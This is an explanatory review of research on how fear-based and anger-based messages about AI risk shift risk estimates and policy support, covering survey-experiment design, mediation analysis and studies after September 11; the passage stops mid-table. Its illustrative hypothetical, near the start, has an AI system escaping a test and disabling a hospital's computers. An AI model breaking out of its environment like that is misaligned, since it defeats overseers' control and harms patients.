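# How fear-based and anger-based messages about AI risk change policy preferences

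## What fear-based and anger-based messages are and how their effects are tested

Some warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) focus on how bad an accident or a loss of control could be, up to human extinction, while others focus on what the companies building the systems did wrong. Psychologists and political scientists have studied the same contrast for terrorism, climate change and drunk driving, because fear and anger may lead people to make different judgements and support different policies. Advocates and officials now face the question of whether people who read a frightening warning about AI want different policies from people who read one that makes them angry.

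An invented incident makes the contrast easier to see. Suppose that an AI system breaks out of its test environment and shuts down a hospital's computers. A campaign group could write about it like this:

> Last month an AI system escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers for nine hours. Ambulances had to turn back. Far more powerful systems are coming, and nobody knows how to keep them under control. The next one could cut off power and water across a whole country. One day such a system could kill us all.

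Or like this:

> Last month an AI system escaped from a test and shut down a hospital's computers for nine hours. Larkfield AI ran that test. Its own engineers warned twice that the test machine had a live internet connection, and its managers went ahead anyway to make a launch date. Larkfield has paid the hospital nothing.

The text about power cuts and extinction is a catastrophe-focused message, one that is mainly about how severe an AI disaster could be. The text about Larkfield is a blame-focused message, one that is mainly about who is responsible for harm or danger from AI, usually named companies or their leaders.

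Both definitions refer to content alone. The labels "fear-based" and "anger-based" are looser, and they make it easy to confuse a text with its effect on readers. O'Keefe (2003), in *Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks*, argued that researchers should define messages by their features and measure the emotion they arouse separately. He compared this with message length, since one text can be longer than another even if readers don't notice. And if a "fear appeal" is defined as whatever frightens people, then the finding that fear appeals persuade only tells a writer to arouse a lot of fear, "but we don't know what sort of message does that."

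The distinction matters because either message can produce either emotion. Someone who reads that nobody can control these systems may well get angry, because people are building them and the reader can already name some of them. Someone who reads about Larkfield may get frightened, because managers who ignored two warnings will presumably ignore a third, perhaps next time at a power station. Materials used in real experiments overlap in the same way. For *Emotions and Policy Views*, Algan, Davoine and colleagues (2025) made two sets of short videos about California wildfires. The fear videos show a woman trapped in her car and another trapped in her burning home, with nobody to blame. The anger videos cover the utility PG&E's failure to maintain old electrical equipment and the small fine it received, but they also show the devastation and the victims.

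Fear and anger are discrete emotions, meaning specific emotions rather than a general good or bad mood. Smith and Leiserowitz (2013), in *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, note that the two can feel about equally bad but differ in their causes and in the thoughts that come with them. Those thoughts include an appraisal, which is a person's judgment of the situation, such as how certain it is and who caused it. Anger typically comes with the view that someone else is responsible, and fear with uncertainty. The main theories of emotion base their predictions on this difference.

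A frame is the selection of facts and emphasis used to present an issue. De Vreese and Lecheler acknowledge in *Framing Theory* that scholars have no single agreed definition, but they distinguish two kinds of frame that people often confuse. An equivalency frame rewords the same content, as when a doctor gives a survival rate instead of a death rate. An emphasis frame highlights different considerations. The two hospital messages are emphasis frames, and their readers learn different things.

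### The outcomes

Five outcomes matter for AI policy, and each needs its own question.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Estimated risk | How likely is AI to cause a disaster that kills millions of people within 20 years? |
| Support for regulation | Should the law require outside safety tests before release (testing), a government permit to build the most capable systems (licensing), or payment for the harm a system does (liability)? |
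| Support for a pause | Should governments impose a temporary halt on the development of the most capable AI systems? |
| Trust in AI companies | How far do you trust the firms that develop the most capable systems to put safety before profit? |
| Willingness to act | Would you sign a petition, write to your representative or change your vote over AI? |

Beliefs about how dangerous AI is and preferences about policy can change separately. A reader may come away thinking extinction more likely without forming a view about licensing. Support for licensing depends partly on efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and can be carried out, and someone newly convinced that nobody can control AI has some reason to doubt that a licensing office could. Liability is little use against extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. It fits the Larkfield story much better, and a reader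 of that story could come to favour liability while thinking AI exactly as dangerous as before.

A message can also move these outcomes in opposite directions. A reader who regards Larkfield as unusually careless may want Larkfield punished and its rivals left alone, whereas a pause would stop them all. Trust in Larkfield could fall while trust in a competitor rises, and a question about "AI companies" in general would average the two. Acting also takes time, which can make people less willing to do it. For legislators and officials, acting can mean drafting a bill, which carries political risks that members of the public don't face. In their work on climate change, Algan and colleagues measured general attitudes, support for climate policies, support for redistributive climate policies and willingness to change one's own behaviour as four separate outcomes.

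### How a message experiment works

Researchers usually test these effects with a survey experiment. They recruit a sample, record traits such as age and party, and have a computer randomly assign each person to the catastrophe message, the blame message or a control group. Everyone then answers the same outcome questions. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in everything else, including traits nobody measured. Differences between their average answers therefore estimate the effects of the messages, plus random noise. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from the political science research network EGAP, explains that researchers don't simply ask people how a text changed their minds because the answers may not be accurate or truthful.

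In a correlational survey, by contrast, Smith and Leiserowitz asked 1,001 American adults how strongly they felt each of ten emotions when they thought about global warming, and related the ratings to support for climate policies. This design can show that worried and unworried people differ in the policies they support, but not that worry causes the difference, since a person's politics might produce both the worry and the policy view.

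Sample size limits what these experiments can detect. Suppose 58% of a control group and 64% of the people who read the blame message support licensing, with 500 people in each group. The estimated effect is six percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about six points. Comparing the two messages with each other usually takes many more people, because both may move opinion in the same direction by similar amounts. An 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap at these levels of support requires a little over 4,000 readers per message. Even if only one message produces a clear difference from the control group, the two messages' effects may still be too close to tell apart.

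The measured effect also depends on what the control group sees. Algan and colleagues showed their climate control group no video, and showed another group a minute or two of lakes and mountains. If the control group reads nothing, the measured effect of the Larkfield message includes any effect of simply thinking about AI for a minute. Dropout can also distort the comparison. Algan and colleagues excluded people who did not watch their video to the end, and if disturbing footage makes squeamish viewers quit, the remaining groups are no longer comparable. The researchers checked for this and report only small overall differences in dropout.

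A finding of no effect is also hard to interpret, because the message may have been too weak, or respondents, including those in the control group, may have already seen its content in the news. Effects on survey answers can also differ from effects on behaviour outside the survey. EGAP cites work by Boas, Hidalgo and Melo, who ran survey and field experiments on information about corruption in the same setting and found very different effects.

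### Emotions from elsewhere

Lerner, Li and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion and Decision Making*, distinguish integral emotion, which arises from the thing a person is judging, from incidental emotion, which has an unrelated source and carries over into the judgment. If someone still angry about a parking fine answers a question on AI licensing, that anger is incidental, while any anger they feel at Larkfield is integral. In practice people feel both at once, but Vastfjall, Slovic and colleagues (2016), in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, observed that researchers had rarely studied the two together, so little was known about how they combine.

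Incidental emotion lets experimenters make people angry without teaching them anything about the policy. Algan and colleagues used it for this reason in a separate survey just before the 2024 American election, where they showed the PG&E videos before asking about trade, immigration, taxes and other topics unrelated to wildfires.

Whether an emotion is incidental depends on the question that follows, though. In that survey, the video about government leniency towards PG&E came immediately before the questions on taxes and redistribution, which included a higher minimum tax on corporations and a ban on corporate price gouging. The video could have affected viewers' answers by making them angry or by teaching them something about how governments treat large companies. Another limitation is that anger about a parking fine has no target in the AI debate, so an experiment that uses it may show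 how anger works in general but poorly predict the effects of a campaign against Larkfield.

### Checking the emotion

Either kind of message can evoke either emotion, so researchers usually include a manipulation check, which measures whether a message produced the intended emotion. At the end of their survey, Algan and colleagues had respondents rate on a seven-point scale how much fear, anger and several other emotions they had felt during it. Smith and Leiserowitz used a four-point scale and asked about feelings when thinking of global warming. The wording matters because feelings "during the survey" include any irritation with the survey itself. Timing matters too, because ratings at the end may partly reflect the policy questions that followed the message, while ratings straight after the message draw attention to feelings and may reveal the study's purpose.

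A useful check measures both fear and anger in every group. If the Larkfield message raises both by two points, reporting only the increase in anger would be misleading.

O'Keefe objects to calling a measure of people's anger a "manipulation check". Readers can see whether a text names a culprit by reading it, and measuring anger cannot check that. It measures a state that may lie between the message and the outcome. He complained that researchers often record such states, confirm that the groups differ, and then never examine how the states relate to persuasion.

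### Why mediation analysis is weaker

Examining that relation is harder than it sounds. Suppose the Larkfield message raises both anger and support for licensing. Did support rise because people got angry? The common approach is mediation analysis, a statistical estimate of how much of a message's effect passes through a measured variable. It compares two regressions:

Support = α + c × message

Support = α′ + c′ × message + b × anger

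"Message" is 1 for people who read about Larkfield and 0 for the control group, so c is the message's total effect. If c′, the effect that remains after controlling for anger, is smaller than c, the analyst attributes the difference to anger.

Participants were randomly assigned to read the message, which makes c trustworthy, but their anger was not randomly assigned. *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains the problem this causes using an example about students and exam quizzes, and the same reasoning applies here. If two people both rate their anger at 5 out of 7 but only one read about Larkfield, the other was that angry without reading anything, and so probably disliked technology companies before the survey began, which is itself a reason to favour licensing. Holding anger equal therefore compares Larkfield readers with unusually hostile non-readers,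 which lowers c′ and makes anger look more important than it is.

The error can be large. Suppose a message raises anger by 2 points and support for licensing by 6 percentage points. Each point of anger actually adds 1 percentage point of support, so anger accounts for 2 of the 6. Within each group, however, people who are one point angrier are 3 percentage points more supportive, because dislike of big companies increases both anger and support. The regression therefore estimates b as 3. Multiplying that by the 2-point rise in anger gives 6, so the whole effect is attributed to anger and c′ is zero. Simonsohn simulated a still worse case, in which the supposed mediator accounted for none of the effect but the standard method attributed all of it to the mediator.

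Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, concluded that even experiments cannot remove some of these threats. Bullock and Green (2021), in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative*, add that statisticians have made this criticism for decades and that researchers have largely ignored it. They prefer to test mediation through the experiment's design, using several versions of a treatment that should engage the mediator to different degrees. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, propose giving a random half of the respondents information about the mediating variable. If the Larkfield message works by making another accident seem more likely, its effect should shrink among people who all receive the same expert estimate of that likelihood. This method suits beliefs better than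 emotions, because a researcher can give people a probability estimate but can't assign them a level of anger.

### When the blame changes, so do the facts

Even a sound comparison of the two hospital messages does not show what caused the difference in their effects. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, showed that readers who learn one fact about a scenario also change their beliefs about other facts about it. For example, readers who are told that a country is a democracy become more likely to think it is in Europe. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the text itself causes the extra beliefs.

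Readers of the Larkfield message learn that the accident was foreseeable, that engineers noticed the fault in time and that the company paid nothing. Each of these facts gives even a calm reader a reason to support regulation, since an outside tester might have caught the open connection and a liability law might have compensated the hospital. Readers of the catastrophe message instead learn that nobody knows how to control such systems, which is a reason to prefer a pause to a safety test. If the Larkfield message then does more to raise support for licensing, and the catastrophe message does more to raise support for a pause, anger and fear may have had little to do with the difference.

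A better-controlled experiment would keep the same text and change only whether anyone is at fault. In one version, managers ignore the engineers' warnings, and in the other, no engineer could have found the defect. The two versions could still differ in what they lead readers to believe about AI. Readers of the negligence version may suppose that other companies cut the same corners, while readers of the no-fault version may conclude that AI is inherently unpredictable and that testing is pointless.

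To check for this, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which ask respondents about background facts that the change should not affect. Here, one could ask how many patients were harmed or how large the company is. If the answers differ between versions, the versions differ in more than blame. Stating such details in both versions helps, but mainly with those details and closely related ones. Asking respondents to consider the scenario in the abstract did not help. Dafoe and colleagues also devised a method in which a chance event in the story creates the difference between versions. For Larkfield, the engineers' warning might reach the managers in one version, while a random server fault deletes it in the other.

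That repair removes much of the difference between the two messages, but blame is itself evidence about danger. Managers who read a warning and went ahead are more likely to do it again than managers who never saw one, so a reader who learns that they ignored a warning is right to raise the estimated risk. A psychologist who wants to credit the result to anger has to account for this, but a campaign group choosing between the two messages can ignore it, because it wants to know the effect of the whole text.

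## What theories of emotion predict

At one time, research on feelings and judgment usually sorted feelings into good and bad, so most psychologists would have expected the two hospital messages, which both bring bad news, to have much the same effect. Lerner and colleagues describe a 1983 experiment in which Johnson and Tversky gave people newspaper stories and then asked how many people die each year from causes such as heart disease. Those who had read upsetting stories gave higher numbers, whether or not the story resembled the cause of death. If it mattered only whether a feeling was good or bad, both messages would make AI look more dangerous, and a campaign group could pick the more upsetting one.

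Later theories predict different effects for fear and anger. They concern elections, disease, pollution and everyday judgment, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

### The appraisal-tendency framework

Lerner and Keltner (2000), in *Beyond valence*, proposed that people carry the appraisals behind an emotion into their later judgments. They started from work by Smith and Ellsworth, who asked people to recall emotional experiences and rate them on six dimensions. Fear and anger are both unpleasant, but they differ on four of the others:

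| Dimension | Fear | Anger |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty: do events seem predictable? | Low | High |
| Control: do people, rather than circumstances, bring events about? | Low | High |
| Responsibility: did someone else cause this? | Medium | High |
| Anticipated effort: does the situation seem to demand exertion? | High | Medium |

An angry person tends to see later situations as predictable, under human control and somebody's fault, even when they have nothing to do with what caused the anger. Lerner and Keltner call this an appraisal tendency. It should affect only judgments that depend on the same dimensions, such as estimates of risk. Researchers on risk had already found that hazards seem worse when people know little about them and feel unable to control them. Fear makes a new situation look uncertain and uncontrollable, so it should raise risk estimates, while anger should lower them.

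Lerner and Keltner first tested this by measuring how prone 97 undergraduates were to fear and anger, then asking them to estimate yearly American deaths from 12 causes, including strokes and floods. Students more prone to fear gave higher estimates, and those more prone to anger gave lower ones, though the anger result only just reached statistical significance. Because the study measured temperament and didn't induce either emotion, it can't show that a passing emotion has the same effect.

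Students prone to fear also tended to be prone to anger (a correlation of 0.48), so Lerner and Keltner estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant. They found that among students equally prone to fear, those more prone to anger gave lower estimates. If the Larkfield message makes readers both angrier and more frightened, the two effects would work against each other and the average estimate might not change.

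It is also unclear what angry people are optimistic about. Lerner and Tiedens (2006), in *Portrait of The Angry Decision Maker*, argue that angry people are optimistic about themselves but not about what happens to others. They cite a study by DeSteno and colleagues in which angry people expected more traffic jams in Boston than sad people did, and they guess that the angry people would also have rated themselves better than others at getting around the jams. An angry reader could therefore think an AI disaster likely and still expect to survive it. But this argument doesn't fit easily with the earlier study, in which the students estimated deaths across the whole United States.

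The kind of event also matters. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, repeated three later studies by Lerner and Keltner with 780 Americans, again measuring temperament. In their account, the framework predicts that anger brings optimism about ambiguous events, whose certainty and controllability are open to interpretation, but pessimism about clear-cut ones. They found support for the framework for ambiguous events but not for negative events, and an AI disaster is both ambiguous and negative.

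Carry-over should stop once someone has dealt with the problem that caused the emotion. Lerner and Keltner cite an experiment in which people angered by a crime judged unrelated cases more harshly, but only if the criminal had escaped punishment on a technicality. The Larkfield message ends with the company having paid the hospital nothing, so it may carry more anger over to the next question about AI than if it ended with a large fine. Carry-over also weakens when people expect to justify their judgments, so incidental anger may influence a legislator who has to defend a vote less than someone filling in a survey.

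Lerner and Tiedens report that anger also makes people quicker to blame individuals, harsher in the punishments they recommend and more eager to act. In one set of experiments, angry people trusted their co-workers and acquaintances less, although these people had done nothing to anger them. Readers angry at Larkfield may also trust its competitors less. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* (2017) adds that anger's effect on perceived risk may be especially strong when people take a risk to redress a wrong or deter another one. Regulating AI has risks too, such as slower medical research, and angry readers may give them less weight.

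In the catastrophe-focused message, nobody knows how to control the systems, the next failure could happen anywhere, and nobody in particular is at fault. These are most of the appraisals that go with fear, so readers should give higher estimates of the risk from AI, and perhaps of unrelated risks too.

### When blame turns into anger

All these predictions about anger assume that the blame-focused message makes people angry, but naming a culprit may not be enough. Wagner (2013), in *Fear and Anger in Great Britain*, used repeated surveys of the same people to study feelings about the financial crisis. In July 2009 respondents answered questions about who was responsible, and in spring 2010 they chose words for their feelings about the economy, including "angry", "afraid" and "uneasy". People who blamed someone were more likely to choose anger, particularly if they blamed the national government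 and, to a lesser extent, the European Union. Wagner's explanation is that voters expect a government to answer to them and look after their welfare, but cannot hold a bank accountable in the same way.

An AI company is more like a bank than a government. If the Larkfield message added that a government inspector had seen the engineers' warnings and let the test go ahead, it might anger more people. But some of them would be angry at the inspector's agency, and they may not want to give it more power.

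### Affective intelligence theory

Affective intelligence theory is mainly about how people reach political judgments and makes no direct prediction about estimates of risk. George Marcus, Russell Neuman and Michael MacKuen, who set it out in *Affective Intelligence and Political Judgment* (2000), argue that people usually rely on habits such as party loyalty. When something unfamiliar threatens them, they become anxious, and then they rely less on habit, look for information and think more carefully.

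Early versions of affective intelligence theory mostly treated anger and fear as one negative feeling. In *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies*, Marcus, Valentino and colleagues (2019) argue that the two have different effects. Anger, in their account, is a reaction to a familiar kind of threat that people already have a routine for, so it strengthens their existing attitudes, whereas fear weakens the influence of those attitudes. They studied support for the far-right Front National in France around the two terrorist attacks of 2015. Anger mobilised people with far-right and authoritarian leanings, while fear made those leanings matter less. They also reject the idea that people must make a series of appraisals before feeling an emotion, and they think fear and anger can arise at the same time.

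Applied to AI, the theory predicts more about who will change their mind than about which policy they will end up supporting. In a hypothetical sample, half the people distrust big business and half distrust government. With no message, 70% of those who distrust business and 40% of those who distrust government support licensing. Fear might make people rely less on their usual positions, changing support to 62% and 48%. Anger might widen the gap between the groups, to 78% and 32%. Average support is 55% in every case, so an experiment that compared only the averages would find no effect of either message.

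Frightened readers would also be influenced by what they found when they looked for information. Their support for licensing, for example, might depend on whether they came across a convincing case for or against it. Readers who are surveyed about policy a minute after the message have no time to look.

### The extended parallel process model

The communication researcher Kim Witte published the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why some frightening health campaigns succeed and others fail. In this model, people who receive a warning first judge how severe the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out.

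People who believe they can act effectively against a threat try to control the danger, for example by getting a vaccine, while those who doubt they can try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject, deny the danger or dismiss the warning as manipulation. Making a message more frightening without offering a remedy can therefore backfire, once the threat seems greater than people's ability to deal with it.

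The catastrophe-focused message describes an extremely severe threat but offers no remedy. The line about nobody knowing how to control these systems further weakens readers' belief that anything can be done. A reader looking for relief from the fear could decide that extinction by AI is science fiction, and so lower their estimate of the risk. Terror management theory holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing beliefs, which is another reason to doubt that messages about extinction will persuade people.

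Witte's model is harder to apply to AI policy than to health because an ordinary reader can't license an AI company the way a smoker can quit smoking. Readers instead have to judge whether licensing would work and whether signing a petition would help bring it about. Someone who thinks licensing would work but sees no use in signing would express support for it in a survey and not sign the petition.

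Efficacy also varies between policies. A pause doesn't depend on anyone knowing how to make the systems safe, but readers may doubt that every country would observe it. Adding a believable remedy could make a message considerably more effective. Roseman (2025), in *An Emotion System Theory to address gaps in Affective Intelligence Theory*, cites an experiment on gun control in which raising people's hope that the measures could pass made them more willing to sign a petition, demonstrate and donate, while lowering that hope made them less willing.

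### Emotions about consequences and emotions about wrongdoing

Gisela Böhm and Hans-Rüdiger Pfister divide emotions about environmental risks into two types, which Kim and Kim (2021) summarise in *Attention to News Media, Emotional Responses, and Policy Preferences*. Consequence-based emotions, such as fear, worry and sadness, are about harm or loss. Ethical emotions, such as anger, outrage and guilt, are about the conduct of whoever caused it. Böhm and Pfister found that consequence-based emotions were associated with a tendency to help or prevent harm, and ethical emotions with a tendency to retaliate.

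The most direct prediction is that readers of the catastrophe-focused message will favour policies that prevent harm, such as safety tests, licensing or a pause, while readers of the blame-focused message will favour making Larkfield pay through liability. These two kinds of policy overlap, because the prospect of paying large damages can make a company more careful, and officials can punish a company by revoking its licence.

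The match between emotions and policy preferences isn't perfect either. In their own survey on fine dust pollution in South Korea, Kim and Kim linked anxiety to support for preventive policies and anger to support for punitive ones, as Böhm and Pfister's work would suggest. But they also linked fear to support for punitive policies. They say that fear, unlike anxiety, involves feeling little control, and suggest that people who see no way to solve a problem may prefer measures with quick, visible results, such as punishing whoever seems to be at fault. So a frightened reader of the catastrophe-focused message might want to punish AI companies even though the message names none.

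### Where the theories conflict

Anger may make people think a danger is less likely but still want tougher action. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported both effects after the September 11 attacks. They are compatible because people may support a policy for reasons besides reducing danger. Liability, for example, also compensates victims. But the main reason to accept the drawbacks of a pause in AI development is that the danger is high. If anger does lower estimated risk, a blame-focused message could increase support for liability while weakening the case for a pause.

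The prediction that anger lowers risk estimates is doubtful when people are angry about the danger itself. Kim (2021), in *The Role of Discrete Emotions in Risk Perception and Policy Support*, expected angrier people to see less risk in fine dust pollution and found the reverse. People who were angrier about the pollution thought it more dangerous and supported policies against it more strongly. This doesn't show that anger raised their estimates, because people are unlikely to be angry about pollution they consider harmless. But the appraisal-tendency framework is mainly about incidental emotion, which comes from something unrelated to the risk being judged, whereas anger at Larkfield is integral to that judgment and comes with evidence of danger.

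The theories disagree about fear as well. In affective intelligence theory, frightened people look for information. In Witte's model, they do something useful only if efficacy is high, and otherwise avoid the subject. Kim and Kim also describe a model by the communication researcher Robin Nabi in which fear makes people disengage and process information less carefully. Roseman's account allows for all these responses. In it, frightened people aim to reach safety, and they may assess the risk, freeze, flee or hide, depending on how close the threat is and whether they can escape. An experiment could compare these predictions by adding a workable remedy to half the copies of the catastrophe-focused message and recording how many readers of each version then open a link to more information.

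Researchers also disagree about how carefully angry people think. Lerner and Tiedens review experiments in which angry people relied more on stereotypes and paid less attention to the quality of an argument. In Nabi's model, anger motivates people to engage with a problem and process information carefully. Researchers could test which applies by following the Larkfield story with either a strong or a weak argument for licensing. If angry readers find both equally persuasive, they are probably not reading closely.

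Wagner's British data also complicate the claim that anger strengthens existing loyalties. Previous Labour voters who were angry about the economy were more likely to reconsider their vote in 2010, while fear had no such effect. But Labour was in government, so many of them may have been angry at their own party. Anger might strengthen loyalty when people blame an opponent but weaken it when they blame their own side. For AI, a reader's reaction could then depend on whether they see technology companies as allies or opponents.

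### Hypotheses about the two messages

The theories give less guidance about fear's effect on trust in AI companies than about its other effects. A frightened reader may trust the companies less for building something they can't control. But anxious people may turn to experts, and many AI experts work for these companies. The prediction for anger is clearer, because people who blame Larkfield should trust it less and may extend their distrust to its competitors.

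The predictions below are hypotheses. Each compares people who read a fear-based or anger-based message with a control group that reads neither. Some table cells contain conflicting predictions because the theories disagree.

| Outcome | Catastrophe-focused message | Blame-focused message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk | Rises, because fear makes events seem uncertain and uncontrollable. Rival: falls among readers who see no remedy and deny the danger. | Falls, because anger makes events seem predictable and controllable. Rival: rises, because negligence is evidence of danger. |
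| Support for regulation (testing and licensing) | Rises if readers think it would work. Existing political attitudes matter less. | Rises on average as a way to restrain the companies. Rival: existing attitudes matter more, so supporters and opponents move apart and the average barely changes. |
| Support for liability | Changes little, because compensation does not prevent a catastrophe. Rival: rises if frightened readers want someone to punish. | Rises more than support for any other policy. |
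| Support for a pause | Rises more than support for testing or licensing, provided readers think governments could enforce it. | Rises less than support for liability, and may fall if anger lowers estimated risk. |
| Trust in AI companies | Falls because the companies seem to lack control. Rival: holds steady or rises if anxious readers turn to the companies' experts. | Falls most for the named company and less for its competitors. |

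## Experiments on fear, anger and estimates of risk

When Lerner and Keltner asked undergraduates about yearly deaths, they measured the students' temperament but did not try to frighten or anger them. *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) reports four more of their studies. Three measured temperament again, and one induced fear or anger.

In one experiment, 75 students answered a well-known problem that offers two programmes against a disease threatening 600 people. One programme saves 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice shows how someone feels about taking a risk. Students prone to fear tended to avoid the gamble and students prone to anger tended to take it, whether the outcomes were described as lives saved or lives lost.

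Another 601 students compared their own chances of experiencing various events, such as a heart attack or marriage to someone wealthy, with other people's. Those prone to fear were more pessimistic, while those prone to anger were more optimistic, much like happy people. In a study of 118 students, Lerner and Keltner then found that fearful and angry people differed much more over ambiguous events than over clear-cut ones. Fear and anger also had opposite effects when the researchers induced them.

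Some of this evidence is weak. Lu and colleagues noted that a few results in the two smallest studies had p-values of 0.055 and 0.08, above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Lerner and Keltner used one-tailed tests, which can detect differences only in the predicted direction.

The disease problem also measures willingness to take a risk rather than how large people think the risk is. An angry person might gamble while judging the odds as everyone else does. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk Taking* cites an experiment by Kugler, Connolly and Ordonez in which angry people took more risks than frightened people on a gambling task. That result is weak evidence about whether an angry reader would think an AI disaster less likely.

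### The national experiment after September 11

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Jennifer Lerner, Roxana Gonzalez, Deborah Small and Baruch Fischhoff tested the theory on terrorism, a danger Americans already had strong feelings about. They published the main results in 2003 as *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*. According to Lerner's account in Schneier (2008), *Security Perception*, they wondered whether the laboratory findings would hold among people who also had a lot of information.

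*Judged Terror Risk and Proximity to the World Trade Center* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2003) describes the procedure. In November 2001 a survey firm invited a random sample of 1,786 people from its national panel, and 973, aged 13 to 88, gave usable answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to a fear, anger or sadness group. Respondents first wrote about what made them most afraid, angry or sad about the attacks, in enough detail that a reader might feel the same way. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip. The fear group received a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism, the anger group received a report of people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks, and the sadness group received an account of a pregnant widow mourning her husband.

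Everyone then estimated the chance of eight events in the next 12 months, from 0% to 100%, for themselves and for the average American. Five concerned terrorism:

- being hurt in a terrorist attack
- having trouble sleeping because of the situation with terrorism
- travelling less than usual
- screening mail carefully for suspicious items
- taking antibiotics against anthrax

The other three were getting the flu, being the victim of another violent crime and dying from any cause.

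Frightened respondents gave higher estimates of risk and planned more precautions than angry ones. The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared people by the fear and anger they already felt. Angry people were also more optimistic that the country could prevent further attacks.

Both groups greatly overestimated the danger. *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (Vedantam, 2003) reports that respondents on average estimated a 20% chance that a terrorist attack would directly affect them within a year, and a 48% chance that one would affect the average American. The United States had about 285 million people, so a 20% risk for each person would mean 57 million people affected in a year. Angry people's lower estimates were therefore closer to the truth. But anger improves accuracy only when people start out too pessimistic, and nobody can check whether people are too pessimistic about extinction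 from AI.

Each group had a little over 300 people, so if individual estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, a gap of about 4 points between the fear and anger groups would be statistically significant. People's estimates for themselves and for the average American differed by 28 points. An AI survey that asks about "you" could therefore get very different answers from one that asks about "people", and the difference could easily exceed the effect of any message.

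### What the terrorism experiment leaves open

The experiment had no neutral group, so the difference between frightened and angry people's estimates could mean that fear raised them, that anger lowered them, or both. Small, Lerner and Fischhoff (2006) explain in *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* that they couldn't have evoked neutral feelings about the attacks.

The groups also differed less in emotion than their names suggest. On a scale from 0 to 8, the anger group rated their anger at 5.4 on average, and the sadness group rated theirs at 4.8. Nearly everyone was angry about the attacks, and the task made some of them a little angrier.

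The content of the clips is another problem. Two of the five terrorism questions were about screening mail and taking antibiotics for anthrax, and only the fear group had just heard a warning about anthrax. Some people in that group may have raised their estimates because of the warning rather than fear. The warning can't easily explain the whole result, because fear also made people more pessimistic about dying from causes unrelated to terrorism.

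The answers to the policy questions may also reflect what people had been told, and not only their emotions. Angry people gave more support to deporting foreigners without valid visas, while frightened people favoured conciliatory policies such as better ties with the Muslim world. ScienceNOW reported that this difference remained after the researchers took political views into account. But someone who has just learned that people in an Arab country celebrated the attacks has a reason to doubt that better ties would help, even if they feel calm. AI policy also has no close equivalent to the choice between deportation and conciliation, since both fear and anger could lead people to support licensing.

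Women estimated the risks as higher than men did, and adjusting for differences in emotion shrank that gap by 60 to 80%. Like mediation analysis, this adjustment can mislead if something else affects both emotions and estimates. The size of the gap also depended on where people lived. Among adults within 100 miles of the World Trade Center, men's estimates for the five terrorism questions averaged 37% and women's 42%, a difference that could be due to chance. Farther away, women gave higher estimates on all five.

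### Anger and the search for causes

Wagner's surveys suggested that people become angry when they blame someone. Small and colleagues looked at the reverse possibility, that angry people are more likely to look for causes. They analysed what respondents in the terrorism experiment had written about their feelings. Five assistants, who didn't know which group each person was in, recorded whether each answer named a cause of the attacks.

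In the anger group, 73% of people named at least one cause, compared with 33% in the sadness group and 37% in the fear group. The anger group's answers were no longer than the sadness group's. About three-quarters of all the causes named were the terrorists, and only 7% were the American government or people in it. The anger group more often named individuals or groups, but also circumstances, such as world fanaticism (31%, compared with 11% of the sadness group). In earlier laboratory studies, anger had increased only the tendency to blame individuals.

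The wording of the questions probably contributed a good deal to the 40-point difference in naming these causes, since the two groups differed by only about half a point in anger. Respondents named the causes while answering the question that was supposed to make them angry. "Why does it make you so angry?" prompts people to say who did something wrong, while a question about sadness prompts them to describe a loss. A stronger test would make people angry first and then ask everyone the same question about causes.

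The finding raises the possibility that a blame-focused message about AI leads readers to look for culprits it never mentions. Someone angry at Larkfield might start to ask why no inspector had checked the test machine. A catastrophe-focused message could have the same effect if it makes a reader angry, but the reader would then have to think of all the culprits.

### A year later

In late 2002 the same team surveyed people from the national sample again. *Evolving Judgments of Terror Risks* (Fischhoff, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2005) found that respondents' estimates had changed in line with what they said had happened to them since the earlier survey. But respondents didn't recognise the changes, and they showed hindsight bias, the tendency to remember an earlier judgment as closer to what a person now knows or believes. Medical News Today (2005) reported that reliving their emotions did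 not reduce this bias.

The researchers also induced fear and anger again in part of the sample and found the same difference in risk estimates. The effect therefore did not depend on the first weeks after the attacks, though the topic and many of the participants were the same. Fischhoff concluded that angry citizens "may exaggerate the probability of success in anti-terror programs". Anger may thus lower the estimated danger by making a response look more effective.

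An AI campaign relies on the same kind of memory when it asks supporters whether its message made them more worried. Asking them to estimate the risk before and after the message avoids this, although people who have just given a number may want to stay consistent with it.

### How well the findings replicate

Later research supports the effect of fear better than the effect of anger. In a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, covering 9,544 people, Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear or anxiety and either taking fewer risks or estimating risks as higher. This correlation is small to moderate and varied widely between studies. Some studies induced fear, while others only measured how fearful people were. Mayiwar and Björklund (2021), in *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, note that the meta-analysis found no difference between studies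 that called the emotion "fear" and those that called it "anxiety".

The findings on anger are more complicated. Lu and colleagues repeated the temperament studies, asking people to compare their own chances of 23 events with those of others of the same sex and age. The table shows how fear and anger were each related to optimism, controlling for the other emotion and happiness. A positive number means that people with more of the emotion were more optimistic.

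| Type of event | Fear | Anger |
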